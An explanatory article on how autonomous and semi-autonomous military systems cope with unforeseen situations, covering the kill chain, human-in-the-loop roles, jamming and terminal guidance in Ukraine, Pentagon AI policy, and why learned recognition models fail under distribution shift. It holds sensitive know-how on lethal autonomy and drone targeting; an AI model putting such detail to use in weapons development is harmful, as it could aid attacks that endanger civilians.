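# How Autonomous Military Systems Cope with Unforeseen Situations When Human Involvement Is Reduced

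## What counts as an unforeseen situation, and how is human involvement reduced?

Autonomous military systems are machines and programs that carry out parts of a military task, including searching for and attacking targets, without step-by-step human control. Simple versions are decades old. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis on the US law and policy website Just Security. An unforeseen situation is one that the people who designed, tested and deployed such a system did not plan for, or planned for wrongly. These situations matter more when fewer people take part in an attack, because someone who is watching may notice that a scene looks wrong even if no instruction covers it.

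In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone spots a missile launcher beside a road, and an operator sends an attack drone to destroy it. Twenty minutes later, as the attack drone comes within range, enemy jamming cuts its radio link. The launcher has driven off, and a bus now stands in its place. If the link still worked, the operator would see the bus on a screen and call off the engagement (one attack on one target). Instead, the outcome depends on choices people made weeks or years earlier about what the recognition software can tell apart and which fallback to build in. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue safely, such as holding fire or flying home. If the drone strikes the bus, the result is an unintended engagement, an attack on something the operator did not mean to hit.

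The jamming in this example is ordinary. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that US forces must assume they will be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). Most current drones cannot continue without their link and fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Designers add autonomy so that a drone can carry on without the link, but this also means it can reach the bus with nobody watching.

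### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also gives the sequence's colloquial name, the "kill chain". Sandboxx's guide *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* defines finding as using intelligence to identify an intended target, fixing as establishing its coordinates, and tracking as following its movements. At the target step, staff choose a weapon and something to launch it from. They then carry out the strike (engage) and determine what it did (assess).

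A target must be identified before the strike, and the Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification, from lowest to highest: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, its intent, which its movement relative to friendly forces may reveal. Staff must also validate the target by checking whether it still serves the commander's objectives, whether the rules of engagement allow the attack, whether the location is accurate and how the strike would affect other friendly operations. The launcher in the example could have passed all of these checks before the drone took off. The bus would fail them if a person or a program repeated them when the drone arrived.

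Military software takes over different parts of this sequence. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. The best-known US example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Every US regional command already uses it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

The usual reference for weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The weapon may still find, track and identify candidates, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The category includes missiles that lock on after launch, for which crews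 rely on procedure to make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. Such a missile can still home in on something else, such as a bus, even when the operator chose the target correctly.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is hard to establish how many exist. Ukrainian intelligence described the Russian V2U attack drone, deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets by itself. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single drone and that the V2U comes closest, but the same paper also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

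| Step | Decision-support system | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix, track | Software does much of the work | Software or people | Software |
| Target: choose what to attack | Software proposes, a person decides | A person decides | Software decides, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Engage | People, using a separate weapon | The weapon, against what the person chose | The weapon |
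| Assess | Software may help | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the attack happens. Just Security roughly equates the first role with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This supervision needs a working connection, so jamming can move a supervisor from on the loop to out of it without anyone deciding to make that change.

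Whether an operator is in the loop or on it also depends as much on orders as on engineering. The US arms maker Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can run a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the signal. An army may therefore be able to reduce human involvement without new weapons, by allowing wider use of the autonomous functions it already has.

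Human involvement can also shrink gradually while people's formal role stays the same, for example when they have less time to decide. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a scenario in which a commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner country's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the file. The commander is still in the loop, but ninety seconds is hardly enough to find a mistake in sixteen hours of other people's analysis, though it might be enough to spot a bus on live video.

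In the best-known real case, which is disputed, Israeli personnel in Gaza reportedly approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military has called the published figures baseless and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Elsewhere, militaries are also moving toward faster targeting with more AI, though the timings are less clear. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software that would give commanders options sooner. The Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

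Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, with AI tools helping to manage the data. That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force. Many teams work in parallel, and air planners normally start detailed work three days ahead, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Legal experts who spoke to CNN asked when and how often a person needs to take part, and critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

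The other gradual way to reduce human involvement is to give each person more machines. A strike with one small drone in Ukraine now takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the explosive payload and a commander who makes the decision. Anduril says it aims to have a single operator control teams of drones. Suppose that one person supervises ten drones, that all ten reach their targets within two minutes, and that checking each target properly takes thirty seconds. The supervisor can check only four targets, so the other six drones attack targets that nobody has checked, even though a human is nominally on the loop for all ten.

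CSIS also concludes that the decisive autonomy will be in the software that assigns targets across hundreds of drones, and it wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover such software. This would be useful because, if a program picks the target and a drone merely flies to it, inspecting the drone alone would miss the errors that an unforeseen situation can cause in target selection.

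### Robustness and reliability

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and defined two words that people often use interchangeably. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, enemy behaviour and communications for which engineers designed and tested the system.

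A drone that correctly recognises 99 launchers out of 100 in desert daylight is reliable in those conditions, but that figure does not show how well it would perform in a snowy forest at dusk. Testers can measure reliability once somebody has fixed the conditions. Robustness is far harder to demonstrate because it concerns performance in conditions that nobody has fixed. The White House also did not specify how much performance a system must retain in such conditions.

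A drone that held fire whenever anything looked odd would spare the bus, but an enemy could defeat it by making everything look odd. The Pentagon rules out that solution in its directive, where minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". A robust weapon has to do some useful work in strange conditions and recognise when it should stop.

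### Five kinds of unforeseen situation

The same definition lists causes of failure, including malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals that imitate real ones). The last entry is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", an acknowledgement that no such list is complete. Sorting the cases by what has changed is useful because designers can foresee some changes far better than others.

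Targets and surroundings may look unfamiliar. Snow or smoke may blur a vehicle's outline, or a crew may weld a metal roof over its tank. Designers can list kinds of weather and terrain in advance, but not every appearance an object may take, especially one that soldiers improvise after development has ended.

Deception differs from other sources of unforeseen situations because an opponent is looking for what the designers missed. An enemy facing a weapon like the Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions, has a reason to switch on a cheap transmitter as bait. Designers should expect decoys and spoofing in general, but they often cannot foresee the particular trick, since the enemy may invent it only after watching the weapon at work.

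A person or building can become a lawful target, or stop being one, without looking any different. The law protects a soldier once he surrenders, though he still wears the same uniform. Conversely, Air Force doctrine describes a building under surveillance that becomes a target only when a certain person, group or piece of equipment arrives. Correctly identifying the soldier or the building is therefore not enough to decide whether to attack. The Cove notes that Australian researchers have proposed an ethical minimum under which autonomous weapons would learn to avoid protected objects and respect signals of surrender. Designers can list signals such as white flags and raised hands, but they cannot list every way people show that they have stopped fighting, and a badly wounded soldier may give no signal at all.

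In a harder example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the lone tanks nearby still belong to the group that the operator selected.

Technical faults and lost links are the easiest to anticipate, because engineers can consider each sensor, processor and radio in turn and decide what should happen when it stops working. Combinations of events are harder to anticipate. The designers of the drone in the example may have planned separately for a lost link and for a launcher that drives away, without considering what the drone should do when both happen at once.

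Finally, systems that work well alone may interact badly. An air-defence gun that classifies aircraft by their flight path could fire on a friendly drone after a software update changes how that drone flies home. Designers can list the systems they know about, but there are soon too many combinations to test. CSIS estimates that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and 400 types form 79,800 possible pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2), not counting software versions or the enemy's machines.

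### Written rules and learned models

How a system responds to any of these depends partly on how its developers built it. Early decision-support systems, from the 1970s on, relied on elaborate decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that experts wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that machine learning has since shifted the work from writing rules to training systems on data.

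A written rule might require the computer to attack any transmitter that uses a certain frequency and lies inside a certain area. A situation is unforeseen when it meets the rule's conditions but an attack would not serve the rule's purpose, as with the bait transmitter, or when no rule fits. The computer still does exactly what the written rules prescribe. An engineer who reads the rule can at least see that it contains no exception for a transmitter on a hospital roof.

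Developers of a learned model show it thousands of labelled images instead of writing a description of a launcher. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model can then recognise launchers it has never seen, from angles no rule-writer would have thought of, so it copes with some kinds of novelty much better than written rules do. But the limits of its competence are not written down. If the training images contained no buses, the model may still assign a bus to one of its existing categories with a high score. Engineers can find this gap by testing, but only if they think to include buses in the tests.

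Many systems combine learned models with written rules. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues describe, uses learned models to detect objects in sensor data and, according to the company, sends alerts when user-written conditions are met. A drone could work in a similar way. Suppose its model scores a bus by the road at 0.94 for "launcher", and a written rule permits an attack on anything above 0.90 inside a set area. The drone would strike the bus because it applied the rule correctly to a wrong classification.

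## What do militaries gain by reducing human involvement?

A person watching live video would probably have stopped the drone before it hit the bus, so taking that person away removes a safeguard. Armed forces accept this because people need time to decide, depend on a radio link, can be killed, and can attend to only a few machines at once. Some roboticists also argue that machines could obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do.

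### Seconds to react

The gain in time is easiest to see in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, roughly where a sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon. At 1 km per second it will hit in 25 seconds, but the crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Say the radar takes five seconds to confirm the missile's path and the launcher takes three seconds to fire. The ship's interceptor also flies at 1 km per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The interceptor takes five seconds to fly that far, while the missile covers another 5 km, so the interceptor has to leave by the time the missile is 10 km away, 15 seconds after detection. Subtracting eight seconds for the radar and launcher leaves the crew seven seconds to decide.

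Slower weapons leave much more time under the same assumptions:

| Incoming weapon | Speed | Time to impact | Latest launch of interceptor | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 25 s | 15 s | 7 s |
| Slower missile | 250 m/s | 100 s | 75 s | 67 s |
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 500 s | 395 s | 387 s |

In seven seconds, a crew can press a button but has little time to question what the screen shows. If six fast missiles arrive together, the crew has little more than one second for each.

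US crews faced something close to this in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen fired ballistic missiles at ships. In Rev's interview transcript *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Vice Adm. Brad Cooper put the missiles' speed at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. A missile that fast covers 25 km in about 19 seconds. Crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon, according to CBS News, and Task & Purpose describes the same pressure aboard the destroyer USS Carney. People still made these decisions, and four American warships shot down more than a dozen of the missiles. A ship warned of a launch can have far longer to respond than one that first detects the missile at 25 km, because a missile fired from 300 miles away, about the longest range in the transcript, takes six minutes to arrive at a steady Mach 5.

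A last-ditch gun that can hit a missile only within 2 km has only two seconds to do so, less than a person needs to read a screen and decide. This is why close-in defences have had automatic modes for decades. In slides presented to the NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, the roboticist Ronald Arkin lists two autonomous systems already in use: the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, and the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile. He also argues that the rising tempo of war forces armies to adopt such autonomy.

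The task also suits automation because very little apart from a missile flies toward a warship at 1 km per second, so a written rule about speed and heading can settle most cases. *Robots and Respect*, an academic assessment of the case against autonomous weapons, distinguishes automatic systems such as Phalanx from more complex machines whose behaviour would leave observers guessing at the "reasons" behind it. People still have a part in the decision, but earlier, when an officer chooses when to switch on the automatic mode. That officer has to foresee what else might fly past, and automatic air defences have shot down friendly aircraft.

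### Drones that outlast their radio link

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers. A small attack drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and delays of two to three seconds are common enough to be one of the main difficulties. A vehicle driving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot steers toward a place it has already left.

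Ukrainian companies responded to jamming with terminal guidance, which lets the drone steer itself through the last stretch. With a module made by one of these companies, The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck in a magnified part of the video and flips a switch to lock on. One algorithm then follows the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board, and costs $50 to $100. The pilot can lock on before the drone comes within the jammer's range, so cutting the link no longer protects the target.

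The pilot still searches for, identifies and selects the target, which makes this a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Kyiv Independent likens the lock to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise treats such functions as limited steps toward drones run entirely by AI. The pilot may, however, lose the chance to call off the attack. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 1 km away flies for another 50 seconds. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot cannot intervene during the final 15 seconds, even if the truck has stopped beside a bus or its crew has climbed out to surrender.

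CSIS reports that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come from interviews rather than trials, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20% to 80%, but that was a preliminary result from one brigade using a product he sells.

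The size of the gain also depends on how skilled the pilot was. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A rate of 70–80% is therefore at least 4.7 times the typical pilot's, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times the expert's. Manufacturers say their drones can follow vehicles at up to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* warns that AI drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". A real gain seems likely, because the mechanism is simple and units reportedly need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but its size is much less certain.

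A hit here means that the drone came down within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius" of the target the pilot chose. If the pilot mistook a farm truck for an army truck and the drone struck it, that would count as a hit. The figures therefore support terminal guidance as a way around jamming, but they don't measure how often pilots attack the wrong target.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, described in July Ukraine's large-scale use of drones that fly 30 to 200 km and home in on targets semi-autonomously, mainly to attack Russian supply convoys.

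Some manufacturers want to go further. ZIR Systems sells a kit that recognises infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars from 1 km away, and is working toward a drone that flies to a zone, then finds and attacks targets there by itself. Under the definitions used here, that would be an autonomous weapon system. The success of terminal guidance is poor evidence for taking this step, because a person picked every target in those attacks.

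### Fewer people in danger, more machines for each person

CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central goal is to remove soldiers from direct combat, mainly because Russia has far more people. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving ones drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

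People steered all of those machines by remote control and made every targeting decision. The attack kept infantry out of danger, but the lives it may have saved support the case for unmanned machines, and only indirectly the case for autonomous ones. Autonomy adds to this benefit when jamming makes remote control impossible or when an army runs short of pilots. It already helps with the shortage of pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day, whereas flying a small attack drone by hand takes extensive practice.

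Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will eventually multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". This increase would come from giving each attack less human attention. A pilot directing a hundred drones on twenty-minute flights would have an average of twelve seconds for each. When CSIS wrote in 2025, Ukraine had not reached this point, and its experiments with swarms (groups of drones that coordinate among themselves) were still small.

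### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US armed forces to become "AI-first". He judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", in which an AI system's behaviour does not fully match what people intend. He ordered seven projects, including Swarm Forge, which pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

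In the memo, Hegseth calls for troops to try out software in the field, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukrainian engineers already do something similar. According to CSIS, they retrain recognition models as Russian decoys and camouflage change. No designer could have predicted every decoy, so learning quickly from combat may protect a system better than trying to predict more threats in advance.

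But developers can learn only from the mistakes they hear about. A reconnaissance drone may film an attack drone missing a tank, but if the attack drone loses its link and destroys the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines, nobody may ever find out. Hegseth also lists test and evaluation (the official process of checking whether a weapon works and is safe) among the areas where "blockers" should be eliminated, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Officials are to track speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions. The unclassified text includes no measure of unintended attacks, so a programme could meet its speed targets while its rate of such attacks rose.

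On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to link the purchase of drones and robots to their use in combat, and to speed their adoption across the forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands are top-level headquarters that direct forces from several services. In June, a Senate committee had proposed a similar command under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

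Money is part of the motive. CBS News reported that the Navy sometimes used missiles costing up to $4 million each against Houthi drones worth about $10,000. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operational capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was to come from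 a bill whose passage was in doubt in October. The Pentagon has also asked for about $54 billion in 2027 for its existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous machines could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. Suppose a car approaches a soldier's checkpoint too fast at night. It may carry a bomb, or a family that has not seen the sign. Waiting a few more seconds would show which, but could kill the soldier. A robot could wait because its army would lose only equipment. IEEE Spectrum lists taking such risks to protect civilians as one of several advantages. Designers can also leave out emotions that lead to anger and frustration, and a computer can combine information from more sensors than a person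 can before it fires. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report violations by either.

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with how people actually fight, and in a published debate calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". On this view, banning every machine that sometimes kills the wrong person would be a mistake if soldiers fighting instead did so more often. The comparison is fair, because soldiers misidentify targets, panic and take revenge, and counting only the machine's errors leaves out the soldiers' victims.

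However, the robot at the checkpoint does not need to be autonomous. A soldier operating it remotely from a safe place could wait just as long, without fear of dying in the explosion. Much of the benefit comes from the soldier's distance from the danger, as it did at Lyptsi. Autonomy could also remove the influence of a remote operator's anger, fatigue or prejudice, and let the robot work without a radio link.

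Arkin also limits the claim by saying that machines should fight only where "bounded morality" applies, meaning that they keep to moral standards within the situations they were designed for. Arkin's examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. A sentry robot might do well in a zone that civilians never enter, yet fail when a deserter walks across it to surrender, unless its designers had thought of deserters. *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, which makes a similar case for ethical robots, acknowledges the objections of unclear responsibility for war crimes, a lower threshold for going to war, and "mission creep". Through mission creep, an army that bought the sentry for an empty zone might later post it at the edge of a town.

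A fair comparison therefore needs error rates for people and machines in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. Suppose that soldiers attack the wrong target in 4% of familiar situations and 8% of unfamiliar ones, while a machine does so in 1% and 30%. A trial in familiar conditions would show the machine to be four times better. If *p* is the share of engagements that happen in unfamiliar conditions, the overall error rates are:

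- soldiers: 4% × (1 − *p*) + 8% × *p*
- machine: 1% × (1 − *p*) + 30% × *p*

The machine and the soldiers make the same number of mistakes when *p* is 12%. The machine makes fewer below that and more above it. These numbers are invented, but real militaries would struggle to make this comparison because nobody knows *p* before a war, and an enemy who discovers the machine's weakness will try to raise *p*.

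Comparing the average error rates of drones and soldiers can mislead for two further reasons, even when the rates are accurate. A thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand soldiers will not do. Cheap machines also make more attacks possible. If a drone force has half the soldiers' error rate but carries out ten times as many engagements, it will hit five times as many wrong targets.

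### Too late, or merely slower

Automation can speed up decisions without improving them. For example, a model might take a tenth of a second to mislabel a bus as a launcher. Commanders could use the saved time to check each target again, but they could also use it to attack more targets, which is a real possibility given the pace of AI-assisted targeting in Iran.

The argument for automating to save time is stronger when waiting for a person would do more harm. A human check that takes 30 seconds would leave a ship with no defence against a missile 25 seconds away, and even a fairly error-prone automatic mode may be better than that. A truck driving at 60 km/h moves 500 metres during the same check, but a drone already following it can often keep it in view. Waiting in that case uses some battery power, exposes the drone to enemy fire for longer and occasionally lets a target escape.

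Some targets escape while a human checks the attack, and over thousands of attacks those losses add up, particularly against an enemy that skips the check. Russia is developing its own AI-driven autonomy for drones (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*), so Ukraine cannot assume that its opponent will wait for a human decision. An army can count the targets that escape during checks and compare them with the wrong attacks that the checks prevent. Without those counts, it cannot know whether removing the check gains anything.

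A jammed drone is a harder case. Once the link is gone, nobody can intervene, even if there is time, but no ship will be lost if the drone abandons its attack. Its designers could let it continue only toward a target that a pilot has just locked, or let it search for new targets on its own. Both designs would keep the drone useful under jamming, but the first relies on a judgment that a person made less than a minute earlier, while the second relies on recognition software working in whatever conditions the drone meets.

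## Why do learned recognition systems fail in unfamiliar conditions?

A drone that looks for new targets after losing its link depends on its recognition software. Most such software is now a neural network, a program that computes its results using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Many of its failures result from the labelled images that developers used to set those weights.

### How a classifier learns

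A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values. A radar image is a similar grid whose values record how strongly each patch of ground reflected the radar's pulses. To train a network to sort images into launchers, tanks and trucks, developers might collect several thousand images and have people label each one. The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are no better than guesses.

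The network calculates a score for each category in every image, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The training program then calculates a penalty from the correct category's share. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, adjusts the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch of images. After many rounds, the correct category usually gets the largest share.

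The usual penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the correct category's share. It is 0.51 when *p* is 0.6, 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A share of 0.6 is enough to make the answer correct, but the penalty keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the shares toward 0 and 1 after the answers are correct.

Developers test a trained network on images held back from training. These usually come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images, so a high score shows only that the network works in those conditions. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use.

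In a wide scene, the software also has to find objects before it can identify them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground through cloud and darkness, calls these stages detection and classification. A system can fail at detection by missing a launcher, or at classification by misclassifying a bus as a launcher.

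### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

A label identifies what is in an image but not which pixels matter, so a network can reduce its penalty by relying on any pattern that tends to accompany the target. Researchers call this a shortcut. For example, if all the launcher photos came from one gravel training ground, the network could score well by recognising gravel.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much radar recognition depends on such shortcuts. The first experiments used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out a large square in the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle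 correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Nobody outside the original project can say exactly which features of the ground identify the vehicle, because the details of the image collection are not public.

Shaya repeated the experiment with a newer set, which covers 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. This time the network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the test used a factory, a city and woodland:

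| Part of the image used | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background from the new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had caused some of the network's errors. But accuracy on the vehicle alone also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so reliance on the background explains only a small part of the drop. Some ground remained in the vehicle-only images, which may explain a little more. The rest of the drop suggests that the network had also learned details of the vehicles' radar reflections that did not carry over to the new scenes.

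A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. It relied even more on the background and scored 16.8% in the new scenes. In other published tests, it did slightly better than the network in the table, so the ranking is uncertain, but both did badly.

### Why the score stays high

Softmax can easily give a bus a score of 0.94 for "launcher", as in the earlier example. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. If the bus gets raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for truck, the launcher's share is:

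*e*⁴ ÷ (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 = 0.94

Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 0.94, because only the gaps between the scores affect the result. An object can therefore match every category poorly and still get a high share for the closest one. The categories' shares must add up to 1, so no share is left for "none of these". Developers can add a category for other objects, but they can fill it only with examples they have thought of.

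A score of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean the answer has a 94% chance of being right. Developers can adjust the scores to match results on images held back from training, so that about nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. That match can break down as soon as the images change. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concludes that AI models "do not know what they do not know". Novelty detectors are meant to provide the missing warning by flagging inputs unlike the training data.

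People can sometimes compensate for a known weakness, for instance by keeping a drone with no winter training out of the snow. This is harder with a large neural network, because nobody can read its weights and see what it relies on. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that users may not know which mistakes are possible, and so cannot set limits to prevent them.

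### A new camera angle, then snow

Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military case in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed that December. Developers had given an experimental program data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then switched to a sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. He blamed the people who chose the training data.

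The trial cannot show how much the angle mattered because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and the report does not give the number of images. Shaya's experiments isolate the effect of the angle by training every network on 230 images of each vehicle and changing only the angle at which the radar viewed the vehicles from above. Networks trained at a single angle were 83–89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

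Figures for Maven, the US targeting system, date from 2024 and are also out of date. Nordot, a news service, relayed a Bloomberg report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Air Force Times puts the lower figure below 30% and applies it to bad weather and poor visibility generally. Neither account gives a score for soldiers in snow. People also find tanks harder to recognise in snow, so the gap there could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points.

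Maven's training data leaned heavily toward deserts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same report. Its first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy within a week of starting combat trials in the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, but it was sorting people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, a different task from identifying tanks. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, she said, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Mistaking a wreck for an intact tank could lead the software to send another weapon to destroy it.

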